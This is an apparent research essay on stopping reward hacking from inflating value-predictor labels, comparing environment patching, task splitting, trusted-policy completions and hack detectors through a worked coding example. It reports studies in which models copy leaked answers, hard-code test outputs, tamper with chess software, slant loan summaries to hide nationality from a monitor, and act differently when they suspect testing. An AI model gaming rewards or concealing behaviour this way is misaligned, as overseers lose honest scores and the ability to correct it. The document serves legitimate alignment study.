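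Model developers have begun to follow similar procedures. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a Xiaomi model, describes a "hack agent" that searched prepared training environments for leaked answers and other weaknesses. The agent repeatedly found exploits that earlier cleaning had missed, and the developers continued until it found none. They kept auditing during training because the policy might discover shortcuts that the agent had not. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of episodes, but the developers also gave those episodes zero reward, so the low rate cannot be attributed to patching alone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

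A repair can also make the grader reject good work. A language model wrote repair tests for Rajan, and of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the reference fix. Zeng and colleagues guard against this by reviewing each repair, replaying known good solutions, and asking a fresh agent to solve the task honestly. When they dropped these checks, Opus 5's honest success rate ended at 71.2% instead of 91.2%.

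The harm to a value predictor depends on which honest solutions the grader rejects. If an overly strict repair made the grader reject a third of the honest solutions that follow careful tests and none that follow weak tests, A's label would drop from 0.60 to 0.40 and tie with B's. As with false passes, a uniform rejection rate would keep A's label above B's.

### When the agent can tell the copy from the original

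A patched copy should look the same to the agent as the original. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two language models learned to hack at rates near 100% when a line in the prompt described the loophole, and almost stopped when the researchers removed that line. This is evidence about policies, but it suggests how a careless patch could affect a predictor's data. A developer who closes the loophole and also deletes the line that mentions it will collect mostly honest episodes. The labels will be accurate, but the episodes will include few of the actions that set up the hack, and the predictor most needs to learn that those actions are worthless.

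More capable agents may notice subtler signs that they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that even small mismatches between test and production environments can reveal a test to a model. If an agent behaved well whenever it suspected a test, a developer searching for loopholes would also find none to patch.

It is less clear how often suspicion of a test changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested language models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of other episodes. But episodes were not randomly assigned to these groups, and the paper found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right answer in a simulated test might be to refuse, but then carried out the hazardous instruction.

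If a developer mixes patched and unpatched episodes, and something in the observations distinguishes them, the predictor can learn that weak tests lead to failure in patched environments and success in unpatched ones. It would then give weak tests a high value exactly where the loophole is open. Training only on patched episodes prevents this, but the predictor must then evaluate observations that were not in its training data.

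### When the reward itself is wrong

Patching preserves the rewards for ordinary actions, so it also preserves any mistake in them. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect bonuses repeatedly instead of following the track. The bonuses are a normal part of the game, so patching its bugs would leave them in place. A reward model trained on races in the patched game would learn that bonuses are good, and the MCVL gate would admit experience that teaches the agent to circle and collect them.

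*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of exploit. In the first, an agent uses a weakness in the environment, such as a fault in simulated physics, to reach a goal the designers wanted. In the second, it stays within the intended rules but exploits an imprecise objective. Patching the environment helps with physics faults but does not change the objective.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers trained language models in simulated systems of rules, including one based on pharmaceutical patents, and added a patch whenever a model exploited a loophole. Over 100 iterations in five environments, the models kept finding new loopholes, and exploitation persisted unless a patch repaired the reward function itself. Many later outputs used the same exploit as before, in wording that appeared to comply with the patches.

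For CoastRunners, the fix would be to reward progress along the track. Opryshko and colleagues suggest potential-based shaping, which assigns a number to each state and rewards the change in that number. Without discounting, a boat that returns to where it started receives a total shaping reward of zero, so it no longer gains reward by circling.

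## Gathering data on different tasks

A developer who cannot find every loophole can change which tasks supply the labels. The developer divides the tasks into two sets and runs the data-gathering policy on the first set, the *data tasks*. The developer then fits a value predictor to the outcomes of those runs, freezes it, and uses it to reward an agent on the second set, the *target tasks*. Scores from the target tasks never become labels, so an exploit that works only on those tasks cannot inflate a label.

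Splitting the tasks takes little work because nobody has to find or fix loopholes. It relies on good work looking similar across tasks and on exploits looking different. A predictor trained on one set of programming problems might learn that programs tend to pass if they were run before being submitted, and this should carry over to other problems. The predictor may also learn that an exploit earns reward, and whether that carries over depends on where the loophole is.

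### Loopholes in a task and loopholes in the scoring

Some loopholes exist in only one task. Suppose the folder for one target task contains a leftover file with the expected output, and an agent that copies the file passes. Opening the file would get a high label in episodes from that task, but not in episodes from other tasks, where the file doesn't exist. The same is true of a grader that is broken on only one task, and of the task-specific exploits that Bercovich and colleagues collected.

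Other loopholes come from the scoring method, so every task scored that way has them. Splitting the data by task does not help with these loopholes, which include the weak-tests loophole in the running example. If the developer gathers episodes on 200 new tasks with the same scoring and about the same difficulty, careful tests (A) will again get a label of about 0.62 and weak tests (B) about 0.90.

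A language model that grades answers can also have the same flaw on many tasks. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave such judges responses with no content, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:", on five reasoning benchmarks. The judges marked these responses correct up to 80% of the time. A developer who gathered data on four of the benchmarks and trained an agent on the fifth would not avoid the flaw. The researchers got better results with a different judge, which almost never accepted the empty responses.

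*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case at OpenAI. One of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to comparable outputs that didn't. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures. The company then fine-tuned new models on these models' outputs, which spread the behavior to several models.

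Many exploits fall between the two cases. In *Maco-RL*, the fixes that agents retrieved from version histories differed from task to task, but the commands for searching a history are mostly the same across tasks. If the data tasks leak their histories too, the predictor will reward the search on the target tasks. The risk therefore depends on whether the setup action, here the search, looks the same in both sets of tasks.

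The inflation U of a label can therefore be divided into two parts:

U = U_task + U_shared

The split can remove at most U_task. In the running example, U_task adds nothing to B's inflation, because all 50 hacks after B depend on weak tests.

The split also prevents the predictor from learning legitimate information about the target task. For example, episodes from that task might show that its bug is in the date parser, but a predictor trained only on other tasks could not use this to reward the agent for looking there.

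Developers can choose data tasks that are scored differently from the target tasks, but this can leave gaps in the training data. If the data tasks come with ready-made tests, for example, the agent never writes tests, so the episodes contain neither A nor B. This removes the inflated label of 0.90 without supplying the correct label of 0.40. The predictor's estimate for weak tests on a target task then depends on whatever they resemble in its training data. Developers could avoid this gap by letting the agent write tests and scoring it with hidden ones, but that would patch the scoring rather than change the tasks.

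A developer could find out which kind of loophole dominates by fitting one predictor to episodes from the target tasks and another to episodes from the data tasks, then using both to score A and B on the target tasks. If both score B higher by about 0.28, the loophole is shared. If only the first scores B higher, the loophole may be specific to the target tasks, or the second predictor may have learned too little to distinguish A from B.

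### The comparison with cross-fitting

Statisticians use a similar split when they estimate, for example, the effect of a drug. They first fit a helper model that predicts patients' outcomes from their characteristics, and then put its predictions into a formula for the effect. If the same patients serve both steps, the helper model has partly memorized their chance variation, and this biases the estimate. *Cross-fitting*, a term defined in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), divides the patients into K parts. For each part, the statistician fits a helper model to all the other parts and uses it only on the part left out. The estimated effect θ is the solution of

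(1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ m(Wᵢ; θ, η₋ₖ) = 0

where the inner sum runs over the patients i in part k, Wᵢ is the data for patient i, η₋ₖ is the helper model fitted without part k, and m is the formula that connects them. Every patient contributes to both steps, but never to the model that makes predictions about that patient.

The equivalent for value predictors would divide the tasks into K parts and reward the agent on each part with a predictor fitted to the others. If q₋ₖ is the predictor fitted without part k, the approval on a task in part k is

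r_A(s, a) = q₋ₖ(s, a)

Every task would then supply labels and also train the agent, and the developer would fit K predictors instead of one.

Cross-fitting removes the bias that comes from memorizing individual observations. In a simulation in the 2016 paper, estimates made without splitting the data were clearly too low on average, and splitting removed that bias completely. But flexible models also make systematic errors, because the methods that reduce their random variation add some bias. Rotating the parts doesn't help with these errors, since each helper model tends to make the same kind. Statisticians deal with them by choosing a formula m that small errors in the helper model hardly affect, a property known as Neyman orthogonality. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which cross-fitting helped relatively little when the formula lacked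 this property.

Splitting the data by task keeps out an answer leaked in one task, which resembles a memorized observation. A grader that accepts weak tests is more like a systematic error, so the remedy is to change the scoring, just as one would change a formula to correct a systematic error.

The statistical method also requires the parts to be independent. When researchers follow the same people over several years, they keep each person's whole history in one part. Similarly, a developer should put all tasks from one code repository in the same part, because a leftover answer file might be available in several of those tasks. Independence is harder to maintain over repeated rounds of training, because the agent that gathers the next batch of episodes has already trained on every part and may bring exploits from one part to another.

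### Does hacking carry over to new tasks?

A split could fail even if the two sets share no loopholes, because a model that learns to exploit one loophole may become more likely to exploit others. The experiments on this measured policies, so they are fairly direct evidence about the policy that gathers the data, which may already tend to hack when it starts the data tasks. It is only an inference that a value predictor trained on one kind of hack would overrate another kind.

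An early test from 2024 used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old. Researchers built eight sets of multiple-choice questions on which the best-scoring answer was not the one a helpful and honest assistant would give. They trained the model on four sets, which included questions that rewarded agreement with the user's opinions, and kept the other four for testing. In each of 15 rounds of expert iteration, the model wrote five answers to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. After training, the model hacked the reward 2.6 times as often as before on the four test sets. The increase ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points across these sets.

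The factor of 2.6 compares the trained model with the same model before training, so some of the rise may come from fine-tuning itself. In a separate experiment, the same researchers found that training on honest answers also raised the hacking rate in most settings. When they compared training on written examples of hacking with their best control condition, the hacking rate rose by a smaller factor, between 1.3 and 2. At least half of the training questions in these experiments were hackable, a much higher share than in most real training.

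*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) adapted two of the 2024 question sets and added six other settings, including one in which a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. The study compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was produced by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model exploited the settings more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Because the training included many coding problems, this suggests that hacking carries over more readily to tasks that resemble the training tasks.

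Part of the increase reflects ability, though, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The researchers also could not tell whether the models had learned to hack during training or had picked up the tendency from honest reasoning problems.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues, in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), trained models directly on examples of hacking. They assembled 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each dialogue, the user explains how they will score the answer, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well. After fine-tuning on these dialogues, GPT-4.1 tried to hack 94% of its chess games against a computer program without being told to, even though this meant tampering with the software and every training dialogue was single-turn. When told to hack, it succeeded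 in only 8% of games, down from 27% before fine-tuning. A control model trained on honest dialogues lost skill in a similar way, which suggests that training on short dialogues caused the decline.

The trained models still tended to hack other tasks when the researchers heavily diluted the hacking dialogues with ordinary ones. They also preferred graders who knew less about the subject. Of these results, this preference is the closest to what a value predictor does, because choosing a lenient grader is a setup action that earns no reward until the grader gives a score.

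A predictor might pick up such preferences more easily than a policy does, since it only has to rate the first step of a hack and doesn't need the skill to complete it. But Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned their models to imitate hacks, whereas a predictor trained on outcomes also learns from attempts that failed. If tampering with files rarely earns reward on the data tasks, its label there will be low. Transfer is also limited in policies. Models that learned to hack in *Countdown-Code* also hacked on two other sets of coding problems, but less often on the harder one.

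### Which tasks to use, and in what order

If the data-gathering policy is being trained while it produces episodes, the choice and order of tasks affect how soon it begins to hack. *SimHack* measured this in 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding puzzles, with two small Qwen3 models and 33 training recipes. The recipes differed in the model, the set and order of the puzzles, the number of attempts per puzzle and settings such as the learning rate. *SimHack* defined the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. A model's hacking rate before training was a poor guide to its onset.

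To avoid running every recipe in full, they built a simulator that tracks, for each puzzle, the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other result. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, and it predicted the median onset for eight new recipes on the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. They used it to choose four promising orders for the puzzles and tested these in real training. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, which were random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last.

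Ordering the puzzles from easiest to hardest, a common choice in practice, led to hacking sooner than many other orders. The researchers suggest this is because it leaves the hard puzzles until late in training, when there are few correct solutions to compete with hacks.

The simulator also estimates how much rewarding a hack on one puzzle raises the hacking rate on others. The largest estimated effect came from a puzzle about counting the ways to colour a grid, where the sample hack returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. The most influential hacks were not the most frequent failures, so a developer who chose which puzzles to remove by counting failures might remove the wrong ones.

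A later onset leaves more time to gather episodes for a value predictor before hacks dominate them. It does not make the labels clean, because almost half of the attempts can be hacks before the onset as *SimHack* defines it. If the policy writes weak tests less often, those tests still keep their label of 0.90. All the recipes drew on the same pool of puzzles, so the runs do not show what happens when an agent or a predictor moves to new tasks.

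Another option is to gather data on easier tasks, which should lower U because honest work gets stuck less often. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games, and for most of them the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty. But easier tasks may not correct the ranking. Suppose honest work on easier tasks solves 90% after careful tests (A) and 80% after weak ones (B), and the policy turns the same shares of stuck tasks into passes as before, 5% for A and 83% for B. The labels are then about 0.91 for A and 0.97 for B. The gap shrinks from 0.28 to 0.06, but the predictor still ranks weak tests higher. With those shares fixed, A ranks higher only if weak tests leave more than 5.7 times as many tasks stuck as careful tests do.

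## Gathering data from a trusted policy

A developer can also leave the tasks and their loopholes unchanged, have a trusted reference policy do the tasks, and train the value predictor on the outcomes. The trusted policy might be an older model that the developer has examined at length.

In the *takeover* design, the agent in training chooses a step and the trusted policy finishes the task from there. The trusted policy takes every step in the *whole-episode* design.

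### Finishing the task many times

The takeover design uses Monte Carlo estimation. The trusted policy finishes the task K times from the agent's step, and the label is the average score. On a pass-or-fail task, this average is the soft label described earlier. The completions differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.

A label from a few completions is noisy. If the true pass rate is 0.60, the standard error with K completions is √(0.60 × 0.40 / K), or about 0.17 for 8 completions and 0.05 for 100. A predictor fitted to many such labels averages out much of this noise. Completions also take computing time. Running 8 from every step of a 50-step episode adds 400 runs.

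In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues applied the method to mathematics. They sampled about 440,000 solutions from small language models and had another model, the *completer*, finish each solution eight times from every step. They labeled a step good if at least one completion from it reached the correct answer. They then fitted a model to these labels and used it to reward other language models step by step. With these rewards, Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on a set of grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on a harder set. Rewarding only whole solutions gave 81.8% and 31.3%.

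Later work has tried to produce more accurate labels with less computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find only the first mistake in a solution. If no completion from the middle step succeeds, the mistake is probably in the first half, so the search continues there. A 16-step solution then needs about 4 rounds of completions instead of 16. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that positive labels are least reliable when only one or two completions succeeded, and most reliable when many did.

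Both ideas suit problems with an answer key, but an open loophole undermines them. Binary search assumes that completions rarely succeed after a mistake, but programs often pass after an agent has written weak tests. An exploit that works nearly every time also produces many successful completions, so its labels look the most reliable.

The choice of completer also affects the labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels from seven completers with human judgements of the same steps and found that the labels were right only 61% to 67% of the time. Larger general-purpose models did no better than small mathematical ones, partly because a capable completer often corrects an earlier mistake, so the faulty step gets a good label. *Math-Shepherd* had found that larger completers gave better labels, but it checked only 160 steps, all from the grade-school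 set, and its older models may have corrected mistakes less often.

The 2026 paper handles this by using a language model to find completions that explicitly revise the step in question, and counting those as failures. This is sensible for judging whether a step is correct. But for a value predictor, a mistake that the agent can repair should not lower the label much, because the finished program still works. That label is accurate only if the agent in training could make the same repair.

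### Who chooses the steps

In the whole-episode design, the agent in training has no influence on the data, but the data contain few examples of actions that the trusted policy rarely takes. If the trusted policy writes weak tests in 2 of 100 episodes, the label for weak tests depends on only two outcomes, so the predictor's estimate is largely a guess. Penalizing the agent for straying from the trusted policy would keep it near actions that the data cover, but would also limit what it can learn.

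The takeover design covers whatever the agent does, including weak tests. But it also lets the agent decide what situation the trusted policy inherits, and the agent may learn to create situations that lead the trusted policy to a high score for the wrong reason. Farquhar and colleagues observed this in their Loan Applications environment.

### The loan experiment

In Loan Applications, an agent reads a loan application and summarizes the factors relevant to the decision. It then accepts or rejects the application while seeing only the summary.

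The researchers generated the applications so that using the applicant's nationality, which the agent is not supposed to do, would pay. They marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, and then flipped 30% of the marks at random. Finally, they made every applicant marked "accept" Welsh and every applicant marked "reject" English. Cash flow therefore agrees with the mark 70% of the time, and nationality always does. A decision earns 1 point if it matches the mark and loses 1 if it doesn't, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

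0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

A *frozen* language model, meaning one that receives no further training, monitored the summaries and subtracted up to 1 point for references to nationality.

The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, while the MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, which was more favourable for Welsh applicants than for English ones with the same finances. The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results hardly changed. They suspect that the model's earlier training had already made it less likely to mention nationality.

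In these runs, the monitor provided the approval for each summary. The researchers then tried using a trusted policy instead. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent still trained on one step at a time, and its own later decision didn't affect the approval, so it had nothing to gain by leaving hints for itself.

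Hacking returned anyway. When the researchers repeated their test of changing only the applicant's nationality, they found that nationality now influenced the MONA agent's outcomes. The agent had learned to slant the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone.

The frozen model was not given the nationality and did not search for an exploit, but the agent still gained from influencing it. Suppose the frozen model follows cash flow when a summary is neutral, and a slanted summary changes its decision in a fraction q of the cases where cash flow gives the wrong answer. Each changed decision raises the score from −1 to +1, so the average score is 0.4 + 0.6q. Even a slight influence therefore raises the agent's reward.

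This experiment used no value predictor, because the frozen model's results served directly as the agent's reward. However, a predictor fitted to stored results would probably learn the same pattern, because its input would include both the application and the summary, and favourable summaries of Welsh applicants would tend to lead to high scores in its data.

This kind of approval is in the half of the paper's list where approval depends more on outcomes. Heath's pilot could not show how quickly safety declines along that list, because its agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

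### Does the hack need a partner?

In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues measured how far the ordinary agent's success depended on making the loan decision itself. They gave its summaries to a frozen model and compared the two scores, using a measure they call the *learned decision advantage*:

(R_agent − R_frozen) / R_agent

R_agent is the average reward when the agent makes the decision, and R_frozen is the average when the frozen model decides from the same summaries. A value near zero means the frozen model does about as well as the agent.

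The MONA agent had an advantage of about 50%. It wrote neutral summaries and learned to make good decisions from them, which the frozen model had not learned to do. The ordinary agent's advantage began low and rose to a similar level by the end of training. Its early summaries exploited the way an untrained model already made decisions. Later, it found a better hack that used its summaries and decisions together, and the frozen model did worse with these summaries.

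The paper concludes that the agent began with essentially a single-step hack and moved on to a multi-step one. This suggests that a trusted policy offers partial protection in the takeover design. The trusted policy would not complete an exploit that requires a partner trained to recognize the signal, but it can still complete one that works on any reader. The measure cannot identify hacking by itself, since the honest and hacking agents ended with similar values.

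### Decoupled approval

Farquhar and colleagues compare the frozen-policy method to an earlier idea, decoupled approval. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) described it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* as a way to deal with agents that interfere with the feedback they receive. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, the *query*. Training changes only how likely the agent is to choose the query.

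Suppose the action that the agent carries out corrupts the feedback. The approval it observes is

δ(s, k) + c(s′)

where δ(s, k) is the true approval of query k in state s, s′ is the state that the executed action leads to, and c(s′) is the corruption in that state. Because the agent chose k independently, the corruption raises the approval of every possible query by the same amount on average. No query gains an advantage over the others, so tampering is not reinforced. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is the same as it would be without corruption, provided the corruption has this additive form.

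They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| One-step training on approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| One-step training on approval of an independent query | 6% | 13.7 |
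| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from one-step training on approval. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the level of an agent with no incentive to tamper. The averages come from only two or three training runs per method.

The approval in this experiment came from a value predictor that the researchers had trained on true rewards, in a version of the task where the agent could not alter the feedback, so exploits had not inflated its labels. Decoupling protected the predictor's estimates from being altered on their way to the agent, but it would not have corrected errors in them. A predictor that had learned to rate weak tests highly would still have given them high approval as queries.

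The loan experiment also violates the proof's main assumption. The frozen model has to read a summary to act on it, so a slanted summary raises approval only for itself. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing* and acknowledge that their assumption is probably too strong for many real settings. Weak tests are also self-aggrandizing, because they inflate the scores of only the episodes that contain them.

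### Honest mistakes that pass

Weak tests can inflate a label even if nobody tries to influence the trusted policy. Suppose the trusted policy takes over in the running example after careful tests (A) or weak tests (B). It solves as many tasks as the original data-gathering policy did, and it never looks for a hack. When it gets stuck, it submits its best attempt, which is wrong. Weak tests accept many of these wrong programs, far more than careful tests do.

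| Opening | Working programs | Wrong programs | Wrong programs that pass | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful tests | 60 | 40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| B: weak tests | 40 | 60 | 30 | 0.70 |

B still gets the higher label, although its lead has shrunk from 0.28 to 0.09. The trusted policy would put the labels in the right order only if fewer than 21 of its 60 wrong programs passed after B.

The inflation of a label therefore has a deliberate part and an accidental part:

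U = U_deliberate + U_accidental

If we trust the policy, we have reason to expect a small U_deliberate. U_accidental may still be large, because it depends on how often the policy fails and how easily the scoring accepts a failure. If the scoring has an open loophole, even a policy that isn't trying to exploit it can produce wrongly labeled data.

The method works better against exploits that an agent must complete on purpose, such as the one in Camera Dropbox. If an agent blocks the camera and a trusted policy then takes over, the trusted policy pushes one box into the hole and has no reason to push in the other. The camera cannot register the box, so the episode runs to its limit of 50 steps and scores 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. An honest delivery in 8 steps scores 0.92, so blocking the camera correctly gets the lower label. A trusted policy would also have no reason to search a project's version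 history for the finished fix. The method works less well when tests are weak, because they accept a wrong program whatever its author intended.

Hidden tests would also correct these labels, but a trusted policy would still be useful in an environment patched with them. It would not lower the labels by wasting attempts on a hack that no longer works, and it would be less likely to use loopholes that the developer has not found.

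### When the agent is better than the trusted policy

Even with perfect scoring, the labels describe only what the trusted policy can achieve from a state. *SCAN* made this point about weak completers in mathematics, and it applies to any trusted policy that is less capable than the agent in training. Trusted policies may usually be less capable, since developers know more about older models than about the one they are building.

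Suppose a third opening, C, is to restructure the program before fixing the bug. A strong agent would solve 80 of 100 tasks this way, but the trusted policy loses track of the restructured code and solves only 30. C gets a label of 0.30, compared with 0.60 for careful tests, so the predictor steers the strong agent away from its best opening. The ranking would not change if the trusted policy fell short of the strong agent by the same amount on every opening, but a weaker policy is likely to fall furthest behind on the most demanding plans.

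An agent can still improve somewhat on the trusted policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the trusted policy's exact value, an agent that optimizes one step at a time does at least as well as the trusted policy from every state. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the trusted policy took over immediately afterwards.

However, the theorem concerns the recorded score, so it also applies to exploits. In the table above, a trusted policy that always writes careful tests has a recorded pass rate of 0.61. An agent trained on that policy's value would switch to weak tests. If it then worked as the trusted policy does, the recorded rate would rise to 0.70, while the share of working programs would fall from 0.60 to 0.40.

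*Math-Shepherd* may contain an example of a reward model falling behind the agent it trained. The researchers had the reward model choose the best of 256 solutions to each problem in a sample from the harder set, and compared its choices with a majority vote. Before reinforcement learning, the reward model was right 37.3% of the time and the vote 35.1%. Afterwards, the reward model was right 41.1% of the time and the vote 42.3%. The researchers think the reward model was no longer good enough for the improved agent. Training may instead have taught the agent to write solutions that the reward model scored highly, which left the reward model less able to tell good solutions from bad ones.

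The labels can also be too high. If the trusted policy is good at repairing mistakes, it will give high labels to careless steps that the agent in training could not recover from.

Uesato and colleagues write that approval should ideally follow the value of the agent's current policy, though they did not try this and expected it to be difficult. It could also let exploits into the data, because the agent in training would finish its own episodes. As a compromise, a developer could check the trained agent for exploits from time to time and, if it passes, make it the next trusted policy. Any exploit that the check missed would then be labeled as an ordinary success in the next round.

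## Removing hacked episodes with a detector

A developer who has neither a patched environment nor a trusted policy can gather episodes in the live environment, with its loopholes still open, and remove the hacked ones afterwards. A hack detector gives each finished episode a suspicion score. The developer drops every episode that scores above a chosen threshold and trains the value predictor on the rest.

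Some detectors are simple rules, such as flagging any episode in which the agent edited the test file. Others use a language model as a judge, and some combine the two. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a two-stage check for ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite a program from scratch without copying it. The first stage searches for patterns that suggest copying, such as download commands, but most of its warnings are false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5 then reads the task, the list of submitted files and the warnings, and judges whether the agent attempted a hack.

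### How many hacks remain

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold. Its *recall* r is the share of hacked episodes that it flags, and its *false positive rate* f is the share of honest episodes that it flags. If hacks make up a share h of the episodes before filtering, their share afterwards is

h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

In the running example, the policy hacks in 52 of 200 episodes, 2 of them after careful tests (A) and 50 after weak tests (B). A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would cut the share of hacks from 26% to 3.6%. But hacks would still make up 9.5% of the remaining episodes with weak tests, compared with 0.2% of those with careful tests. A developer who looked only at the overall share would miss this difference.

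The number of remaining hacks depends almost entirely on recall. The false positive rate mainly determines how much honest data the developer loses, which matters most when hacks are rare. If the policy hacked in 1% of 10,000 episodes, the same detector would flag 90 hacks and 495 honest episodes, so about 85% of the discarded episodes would be honest. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

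### Why dropping hacks can mislead

Even after a perfect detector removes every hacked episode, B is still ahead of A, with 40 successes in 50 episodes (0.80) against 60 in 98 (0.61). This is because the removed episodes came from tasks on which honest work got stuck.

With no false positives, the expected label after dropping is

(V + (1 − r)U) / (1 − rU)

where V is again the share of episodes solved honestly and U the share that pass only through a hack. As recall rises from 0 to 1, B's label falls only from 0.90 to 0.80, while A's stays between 0.61 and 0.62. Better detection therefore cannot fix the ranking. Dropping would have worked with a perfect detector if the policy had hacked at most 34 of its 60 stuck tasks after B.

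Dropping is unbiased under the following condition: given the state and action, whether the policy hacked must be independent of whether honest work would have succeeded. In symbols,

P(honest work would succeed | s, a, no hack) = P(honest work would succeed | s, a)

A policy that tossed a coin before each task to decide whether to hack would meet this condition. After B, it would hack about 50 of 100 tasks and solve 20 of the other 50 honestly, so dropping the hacks would give the correct label of 0.40.

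Real agents seem to be closer to the running example, at least before training has taught them to hack. In *Countdown-Code*, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution, though some models trained in that environment later abandoned correct solutions and hacked instead. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, nine of which had tests that could reject correct programs. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded expected answers on four of those nine problems and on only one of the other 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but the pattern fits an agent that hacks when its honest solutions fail the tests.

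The predictor may avoid some of the bias because the state includes the task description. If the description showed which tasks honest work would fail at, the predictor would learn to give those tasks a low value from the 10 recorded failures that remain after B. But a description usually reveals only part of a task's difficulty, and 10 failures are much weaker evidence than 60.

### Marking hacks as failures

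A developer can instead keep the flagged episodes and change their scores to 0. The expected label is then

V + (1 − r)U

This is the numerator of the formula for dropping. Dropping divides it by the share of episodes that remain, which raises B's label more because more of B's episodes were dropped.

| Treatment of flagged episodes | Label for A | Label for B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the score unchanged | 0.62 | 0.90 |
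| Drop, 90% recall | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Drop, perfect recall | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Mark as failure, 90% recall | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Mark as failure, perfect recall | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Marking hacked episodes with recall r gives the same labels as a patch that stops a share r of the hacks, so A is again ahead once recall exceeds about 58%. The detector does not have to be very good, as long as it catches the hacks that follow weak tests as often as it catches others.

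Marking hacked episodes as failures can also bias the labels. If the coin-tossing policy hacked half of its tasks after B, marking would give B a label of 0.20. That is the share of tasks on which this policy produces a working program, but an honest agent would produce one on 0.40 of them. Marking is accurate when the policy hacks as a last resort, while dropping is accurate when hacking is unrelated to difficulty. Restarting some hacked episodes from just before the hack, with the loophole closed, would show which case applies.

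That test requires knowing where the hack begins, which is hard in a long episode. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark that tests how well AI research agents locate hacks, and concludes that current agents do not do this well enough.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares dropping flagged episodes with penalizing them, but for training policies, which can learn to evade the detector.

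A score of 0 is too harsh when tasks give partial credit. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, had language models match orders to delivery records. The agent's score is the share of orders on its own list that it has marked complete, and the loopholes let it shorten the list or mark unfinished orders complete. In one scripted episode, the agent handles three of six orders properly, removes the others from the list and scores 1.0. Kezendirane replays the actions, puts the missing orders back and recalculates the score as 0.5. Using the corrected score as a label would credit the real work without the inflation, but this only works for manipulations that the developer knows how to undo.

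In a companion episode, the agent makes honest mistakes on three of the six orders, marks all six complete and also scores 1.0. There is no manipulation to undo, so the corrected score stays at 1.0. A detector that looks for deliberate hacks would leave this label inflated too, and it would also miss a wrong program from a trusted policy that happened to pass weak tests. Hidden tests would catch both kinds of inflation.

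### What false alarms do to the labels

False alarms affect the label differently depending on whether flagged episodes are dropped or marked as failures. When the detector flags an honest failure, marking changes nothing because the episode already has a score of 0, but dropping it raises the label by removing a real failure. When the detector flags an honest success, both treatments lower the label, but marking lowers it more because it counts the success as a failure.

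If a detector flags a share f of honest successes and a share r of hacks after both openings, marking ranks A above B when

(1 − f)[V(A) − V(B)] > (1 − r)[U(B) − U(A)]

In the running example, this condition is 0.20(1 − f) > 0.48(1 − r). At 90% recall, A's label would stay higher until the detector flagged 76% of honest successes, although both labels would be far too low by then.

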